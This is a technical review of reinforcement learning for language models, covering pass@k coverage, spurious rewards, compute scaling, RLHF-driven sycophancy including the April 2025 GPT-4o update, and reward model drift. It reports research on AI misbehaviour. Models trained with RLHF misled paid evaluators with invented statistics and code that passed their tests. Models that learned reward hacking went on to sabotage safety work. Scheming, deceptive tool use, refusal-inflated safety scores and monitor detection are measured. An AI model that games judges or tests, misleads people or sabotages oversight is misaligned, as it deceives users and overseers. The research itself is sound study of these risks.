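Most of the narrowing came late in training. By step 150, pass@1 on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by another 4.4 points. At 128 prompts per step, the model had practised each training problem about 29 times by step 450, so overfitting to a small set could explain part of the decline. The narrowing also depended on the algorithm. A model trained with Reinforce++, a relative of GRPO, scored slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on both sets of Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

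The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a run of 51 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, because the base model assigned it about as high a probability per token as its own more typical responses. They tested this on only two problems, using perplexity, a measure that is lower when text is more predictable. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. One token with a probability of one in a thousand raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by 0.7%.

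Yue and colleagues' explanation is that a language model has too many possible responses to search without guidance. Pre-training guides it towards sensible ones, which lets it earn some reward, but responses very different from these are mostly nonsense and earn none. Imitating a stronger model avoids this limit. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ tested. In a later talk, they reported that a preliminary test on Magistral-medium, a near-frontier model trained purely with rule-checked rewards, gave the same result as their tests on smaller models.

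### Solved or guessed?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting any given answer within 1,024 tries. To try to rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME questions that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

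Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a language model to check reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, possibly because all its training problems had whole-number answers.

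Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, and suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta_0$. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta_0)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta_0)}{\sigma}$$

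where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 10% of responses reason correctly, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta_0 = 0.1$, correct reasoning receives an average advantage of +1.9 and flawed reasoning −0.2. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, although each lucky guess still earns full reward. The effect also runs out. In their reproduction of the DAPO training, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time after 400 steps, but for the median question only about 70% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. Since every response earned the same reward, GRPO could no longer correct the rest.

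The AIME result depends on the model that checked the solutions. Wen and colleagues inspected some of its rejections by hand and agreed with them, but the checker is a reasoning model and may follow solutions more easily when a model trained for long reasoning wrote them. Their coding result doesn't have this weakness, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which was trained by reinforcement learning starting from a distilled model, beat that model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even at large $k$. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with another distilled coding model, DeepCoder-14B, so neither result holds for all coding models.

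### When training widens coverage

Another reply is that the runs that narrowed coverage were too short and used too few kinds of task. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested longer training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, on a mixture of reasoning tasks. It kept training stable with a KL penalty, periodic policy resets and controls on output variety, and it reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. But it also reported losses in pass@k, as Wen and colleagues point out.

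*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that both sides are right about different tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a puzzle that was not in the training and that Qwen had rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, although its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of its pass@1024 change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

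A model in which training only changes how often the policy picks each existing strategy can produce gains and losses of this kind. In the simplest version, training eventually removes every strategy except those that the training problems favour, and the remaining ones keep their relative frequencies. If $\pi_0$ is the base model's distribution over strategies, $S$ the set that training favours and $M$ the set that works on a new problem, the success rate changes as follows:

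$$\pi_0(M) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the base model uses algebra 30% of the time and substitution 10% of the time, and training leaves only these two, in the same proportion. The success rate then rises from 10% to 25% on a problem that only substitution solves, and falls to zero on one that only enumeration solves. Pass@k at large $k$ depends mostly on problems with success rates near $1/k$, so changes to a few rare strategies can raise or lower coverage on a benchmark. The proof assumes a much simpler network than a real language model, and training rarely removes a strategy completely from a real policy.

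Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in each Qwen version's responses to 240 questions, with 16 responses per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. On one coding question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is faster. The base model may still be capable of the missing strategies, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be absent from 16 responses 44% of the time.

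### Starting during pre-training

A fully trained base model has already been trained on many solutions, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning added anything new. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) instead started reinforcement learning partway through pre-training. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. At each checkpoint they compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and one followed by the other.

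After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone gave a higher pass@1 than supervised fine-tuning and matched the two combined, even though it never showed the model a written solution.

The order of training also changed the effect on coverage. Reinforcement learning straight from the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model the solutions, so reinforcement learning only refined them. But 32 attempts is too few to show that an ability is new. If training raised a problem's success rate from 0.5% to 5%, its pass@32 would rise from 15% to 81%, even though the model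 could sometimes solve it before training.

The results also varied between runs. For the earliest checkpoints, the paper reports the best of four runs. In an unfavourable run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a favourable one, but pass@1 on GSM8K barely improved and pass@32 fell. On the harder MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning alone improved the checkpoints by 5–10% but never matched supervised fine-tuning. A later version of the paper reports that whether reinforcement learning works depends more on relevant pre-training data than on model size.

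Reinforcement learning can also draw its reward from pre-training text. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for using reasoning to correctly predict the next segment of a text, which requires no human labels. With Qwen3-8B-Base, they report gains of 4.6% in continued pre-training and 3.4% when the resulting model was the starting point for further training. These are gains in average performance, so they don't show whether coverage increased.

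### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) showed that a model can improve even when the reward contains no information. Qwen2.5-Math models scored substantially higher on mathematics problems after training with rewards assigned at random, whether or not their answers were right. The same training did little for Llama and OLMo models.

This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. If the advantage $A$ is independent of the response $y$, the expected policy gradient is

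$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

since the second factor is always zero. The proposed explanation is the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. If a token's probability can rise by at most a fifth, a token at 2% has to stop at 2.4%, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit of 108%. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and training drifts towards whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included working through problems by writing Python code, a habit that happened to go with correct answers.

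To show that a reward taught a model something, researchers therefore need to train the same model with random rewards, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did for their calibrated judge. The experiments also need to include a second family of models, and test problems newer than the base model's training data. Comparing against a well-prompted base model also helps, because some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave base models no worked examples, so part of the rise in pass@1 in their experiments may come from learning the format. This is less of a problem for their finding that base models catch up, since poor formatting would lower the base models' scores.

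### What carries over to learned rewards?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rule-checked rewards. Some of the conclusions should also hold for learned reward models, because the policy still learns only from its own responses, and making one method more common can still crowd out another.

Learned rewards may narrow a policy even more. A rule-checked reward gives every correct answer the same score, so the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective keeps correct answers in their original proportions. A reward model can give correct answers different scores. If two correct answers start out equally common and score 1.2 and 1.0, the optimal policy with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ produces the first about 55 times as often as the second.

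Direct measurements are scarce. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on HumanEval at pass@100 after training on human preferences, so a learned reward doesn't always reduce coverage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than supervised fine-tuning did, but made outputs much less varied. Less varied wording doesn't necessarily mean that a model can solve fewer problems, so measuring pass@k before and after training against a reward model would be more informative.

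The proof by Wen and colleagues applies to a learned reward model only if the model scores sound reasoning higher, on average, than flawed reasoning. Persuasive mistakes can prevent this. Predictions of how far performance can rise with more training are even harder to apply to learned rewards, because the learned score can keep rising after true quality has started to fall.

### A curve for the gains from compute

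Khatri and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the outcome of a long run from its early stages. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on training an 8-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, and measured the average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset. A saturating curve fitted the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

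$R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.25, the ceiling is 0.61, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 3,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1. The rate is then 0.43 after 3,000 hours, 0.52 after 9,000, 0.57 after 27,000 and 0.60 after 81,000, so each tripling of compute adds less than the one before.

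The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and it predicted the second half closely. They did the same for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Some choices appeared to raise the ceiling:

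| Mainly moved the ceiling | Mainly moved the speed |
|---|---|
| Larger model | How the loss averages over tokens and responses |
| Longer responses, up to 32,000 tokens | How advantages are normalised |
| More prompts per batch | Order and selection of problems |
| Form of the loss function | How generation and training overlap |
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | |

More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them otherwise compute slightly different probabilities. However, whether a choice affects the ceiling or mainly the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most reversals hardly changed the ceiling and mainly slowed learning. In the combined recipe, even the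 precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences mean little.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula used to fit the results. Cheng and colleagues compared the saturating curve with one that rises by the same amount for every doubling of compute. Over 200 training steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, the run on mathematics alone followed the second curve more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

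A model can improve smoothly with compute without gaining new abilities. Suppose a policy has only two strategies, one that works and one that fails. Under the plain policy gradient, the probability $p$ of choosing the working strategy grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. Growth is about 640 times as fast at 50% as at 1%, then slows again as $p$ approaches 100%. The result is an S-shaped rise, even though the model had both strategies from the start. Cheng and colleagues derive both curves as approximations in a more general model of the same kind.

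### How expensive are the gains?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in essays published in 2025, including *How Well Does RL Scale?*, that gains from reinforcement learning require a great deal of compute. One reason is that the model gets little information from each attempt. A verdict of right or wrong contains at most one bit, and only 0.72 bits if the model succeeds 20% of the time. In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, the model could write up to about 14,000 tokens before receiving that verdict, whereas in pre-training it learns from every token of text. Ord's other reason is that published charts show performance rising with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute.

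Developers have so far been able to make large increases in reinforcement learning compute because it started from a small base. Reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much compute as pre-training for InstructGPT and, according to Khatri and colleagues, 3.75% for R1-Zero. They also cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. If reinforcement learning starts at 3.75% of pre-training compute, the first tenfold increase adds about a third to total training compute, and the second more than triples the new total.

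One objection is that bits are a poor measure of value. Much of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording, while a reward directly concerns success at a task that developers care about. R1-Zero's large gain from a small share of compute supports this. More efficient methods can also shift the whole curve, as the change in numerical precision did for Khatri and colleagues' baseline recipe. And progress on any fixed test has to slow as the score approaches 100%, so a plateau may only mean that the test has run out of hard problems. But that doesn't explain the plateau of the 8-billion-parameter model, whose estimated ceiling was 61%. It still failed many problems of the kind it had trained on, and according to the fitted curve, more of the same training would not have solved them.

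## Does optimising for approval improve behaviour or only its appearance?

Most of the gains in the previous section were in answers that a program could check. When the reward is a judge's approval instead, the policy earns it for what the judge notices, and a mistake that the judge misses costs nothing. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and its judges approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training can raise its approval rate in two very different ways:

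| | Share of answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| More answers become right | 75% | 90% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

Improving behaviour and improving only its appearance earn the same average reward, so training favours whichever is easier for the model to learn. On hard questions, arguing well for a wrong answer may be easier to learn than finding the right one.

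People can often see when overoptimisation has made a model's answers worse, but not if they have the same blind spots as the reward model.

### Agreeing with the user

Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it endorses a user's beliefs even when they are false. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in several AI assistants trained with human feedback. They then looked for its source in the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its helpful assistant. They labelled features of the responses, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and used a Bayesian logistic regression to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a response, so the data rewarded both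 honesty and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

Those comparisons date from 2022, but later models are still sycophantic. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, gives models plausible but false mathematical claims based on competition problems. Even the best model tested went along with the false claim in 29% of cases. On a task like this, sycophancy makes a model less capable as well as too agreeable, because a proof of a false statement is wrong.

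Newer evidence suggests that preference data favours agreement less consistently than the 2023 result implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

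A weak preference for agreement can still have a large effect once a policy trains against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of the effect for the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. In this report's notation, and for prompts where the user is wrong, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{response agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{response corrects}\big]}$$

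where both averages are over the responses the model gave before training. Suppose the model initially agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. The table gives its rate of agreement after training in two cases:

| Reward model's scores | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing always scores 0.2 more than correcting | 30% | 34% | 76% |
| Correcting scores 1; agreeing scores 0, except that one agreeing response in a hundred scores 2 | 30% | 14% | 99% |

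In the first case, the gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the agreeing response only 55% of the time, which would be easy to overlook in a dataset. With a weak KL penalty, this gap is enough to make the model agree with most false beliefs. In the second case, the reward model usually scores corrections higher, and light training makes the model less sycophantic. Heavier training reverses this, because a few agreeing responses have the highest scores. A test early in a run can therefore wrongly suggest that further training will reduce sycophancy.

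The effect is small if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with. In the first case with β = 0.1, a model that started at 1% would reach only 7%. A model that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user says is therefore partly protected.

Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration they tested. They also derived the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreement. In the first case above, subtracting 0.2 from the score of every agreeing response would be enough. But someone has to identify the prompts where the user is wrong, since a penalty applied everywhere would also train the model to contradict users who are right.

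### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines rewards for responses that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model remembers past conversations, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

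Changing the weights of two rewards can push a model towards flattery even when neither reward changes. As an invented example, suppose the main reward scores an honest response 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest response scores 0.14 higher overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering response scores 0.02 higher, and training pushes the model towards it.

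OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison with a model trained without the new thumbs-based reward, so we don't know how much of the change that reward caused. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one response at the time, which may have little to do with whether the advice was good.

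OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Results on its standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, were generally good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their concerns were about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the new version.

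The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy that has learned to please users in the moment will do well on all of these. The testers' impressions deserved more weight than the small number of testers suggested, because they were judging something other than whether the model pleased them in the moment.

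By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

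### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

Users can like flattery without being mistaken about facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can mislead people who are trying to be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they paid people to judge answers whose correctness they already knew.

The experiments used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

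For the reading task, the researchers tried two learned reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from different models. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. But they had noticed that people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements.

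Thirty-five native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. They judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for being right. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that they accepted, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

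| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. With the reward model made for the reading task, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Their error rate also rose by more than their approval rate, which implies that they rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

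Lack of effort does not explain the result. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was not limited to a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after RLHF.

The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the models to sound better without becoming more accurate. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the answers became more accurate, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that models this small had room to improve at the tasks, and that sounding better was not the only way to raise the reward.

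After RLHF, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Its incorrect programs often passed all of these tests, even though the model had never seen them in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

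The time limits probably made the effect larger. Reading 5,000 tokens carefully takes most people well over ten minutes, so evaluators given three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. But preference data has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots online are often untrained and may spend about a minute on each comparison. The experiments used small models and only two tasks. The reading results are the direct evidence about learned rewards, because the reward in the programming task was a rule that copied people's habits.

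Approval and accuracy can also rise together, as they did for InstructGPT. Its labellers could compare a summary with the text it came from, which is much easier than checking a claim about a long passage in three minutes. Training on approval is most likely to improve an answer's substance when the judge can check it.

### Does bad behaviour spread, and does good behaviour?

Agents that use tools and work through long tasks can exploit the programs that score them, much as the programming model exploited its two simple tests. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, reported in June 2026 that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that such cheating can also affect behaviour elsewhere. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently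 Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the models in that experiment read about ways to cheat and then trained on tasks where cheating earned reward. They learned to cheat reliably, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Both findings concern scoring programs, and public reports do not show what part learned rewards played.

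Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious harm and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user writing about a supplement for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real.

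Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. For the Crohn's example, these included clearly retracting the claim and not inventing further citations. Training rewarded responses that showed the trait, but the paper does not specify who or what applied the criteria. It was most likely a model judge, given the amount of training.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same compute. On 53 evaluations built separately from the training data, the model trained on traits did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three losses were statistically significant.

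Two further experiments make it harder to attribute the gains to pleasing a particular judge. In one, the special conversations were all about health, yet the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. In one of these evaluations, which gave models coding tasks they could not complete honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when the reward targeted the traits. This is the most useful result for the question of approval, because general helpfulness is close to what ordinary preference data rewards. Realistic conversations alone did not produce the improvement, which depended on judging criteria that specified honesty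 and caution.

### How much of the improvement is real?

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. The model trained on traits refused more often than the comparison model, both on the alignment evaluations (23.9% versus 13.2%) and in everyday conversations (2.7% versus 1.5%). Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models on questions that neither had refused. The model trained on traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

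That average includes seven tests of the trained traits themselves, where the gains were largest. On the other 13 evaluations the average gain was 0.06, and it varied a great deal:

| Evaluation, without refusals | Comparison model | Trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Medical questions | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Avoiding deceptive use of tools | 0.05 | 0.12 |
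| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Avoiding scheming | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.61 | 0.61 |

There is good evidence that behaviour on cheating and medical advice changed in ways other than more frequent refusal, but the evidence is weak for scheming and deceptive reasoning. Refusing to take part in a scheme can be the right response, and when it is, leaving refusals out hides a real improvement.

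A model might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. Some of the benchmark gains may not carry over to ordinary use, although the evaluations also differ in what they measure and how much room they leave for improvement.

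Training might also have taught the model to hide misconduct. To test this, the researchers measured how well a monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions could detect bad behaviour. Detection was similar or better after training on traits. In the same tests, the rate of scheming fell from 68% to 39%, and deceptive use of tools fell from 91% to 68%. Cheating on impossible coding tasks hardly changed, from 50% to 47%, despite the large improvement on the other measure of cheating. How much cheating fell seems to depend heavily on the version of the test.

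The researchers also told the models to give bad medical advice. This lowered the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, but the other model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be careful, so the training had not just made the other model ignore instructions.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the one trained on traits also kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the control. But the control in this experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on traits. The researchers acknowledge this and call for further work to separate the two causes.

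Outside researchers designed many of the 53 evaluations, and doctors wrote the marking criteria for some of the health ones, which somewhat reduces the risk that the tests favour the method. But OpenAI trained the models and ran the evaluations, and other researchers would need its help to repeat the ones based on its users' conversations. The paper's error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, and repeated runs have differed considerably in other reinforcement learning experiments.

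The same training appears to have improved general abilities. Accuracy on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and the share of software tasks completed on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. A gain of 4.8 points in competition mathematics was not statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures only as evidence that the training did no damage, and they don't explain why replacing 5% of the standard data should make a model better at science and programming. If the gains hold up in repeated runs, they would be a larger alignment bonus than the one Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The training also rewarded specific good behaviour instead of general approval.

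## Can the reward model keep up with the model it trains?

A reward model learns from one policy's responses and then scores the responses of a policy that changes at every step. Suppose the quality of an answer follows $4x - x^2$, where $x$ is its length in hundreds of words, so answers improve up to 200 words and then get worse. The SFT model writes up to 100 words, and the reward model can fit only a straight line. The best fit to those short answers rises by 3 points per hundred words, so every extra word earns a higher score. Training therefore pushes the policy past 200 words, and at 400 words its answers are as bad as blank ones. A line fitted to answers of around 300 words would fall by 2 points per hundred words, which would train the policy to write shorter answers again.

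Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. More comparisons between short answers wouldn't fix it, because the line already fits them as well as a line can. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the broader argument that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the SFT model's responses is generally not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited comparisons.

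The people who supply the comparisons can also fall behind. Once a policy's answers are too long or technical for them to assess, their new comparisons may no longer show which answer is better.

### New labels in every round

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy, as Anthropic did about once a week in 2022. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examined whether this ends overoptimisation or only postpones it. The researchers ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the gold model compared new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it.

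Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model's preferences. But for most versions of the method, the gains became small after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after four.

Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, perhaps partly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the combined dataset was four times as large as the alternatives, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Anthropic's experiment used equal numbers of comparisons, so it is better evidence that freshness itself helps.

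The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the SFT model was reliable, although it discards the previous round's policy training. Other starting points, such as the last round's policy, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. When a policy has collapsed onto a few kinds of response, even a good reward model has few distinct responses to score.

With this remedy, the labeller supplies new information in every round. The gold model could judge the last round's responses as easily as the first round's, but people might find the later ones harder to judge. The choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers did become harder to predict as the responses improved.

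### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model without any new labels. Their method retrains it on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the policy has become four times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair gets twice the weight. In the opening example, a few 300-word answers in the old data would dominate the fit and make the line slope downwards. Reweighting could not help if the old data contained no such answers.

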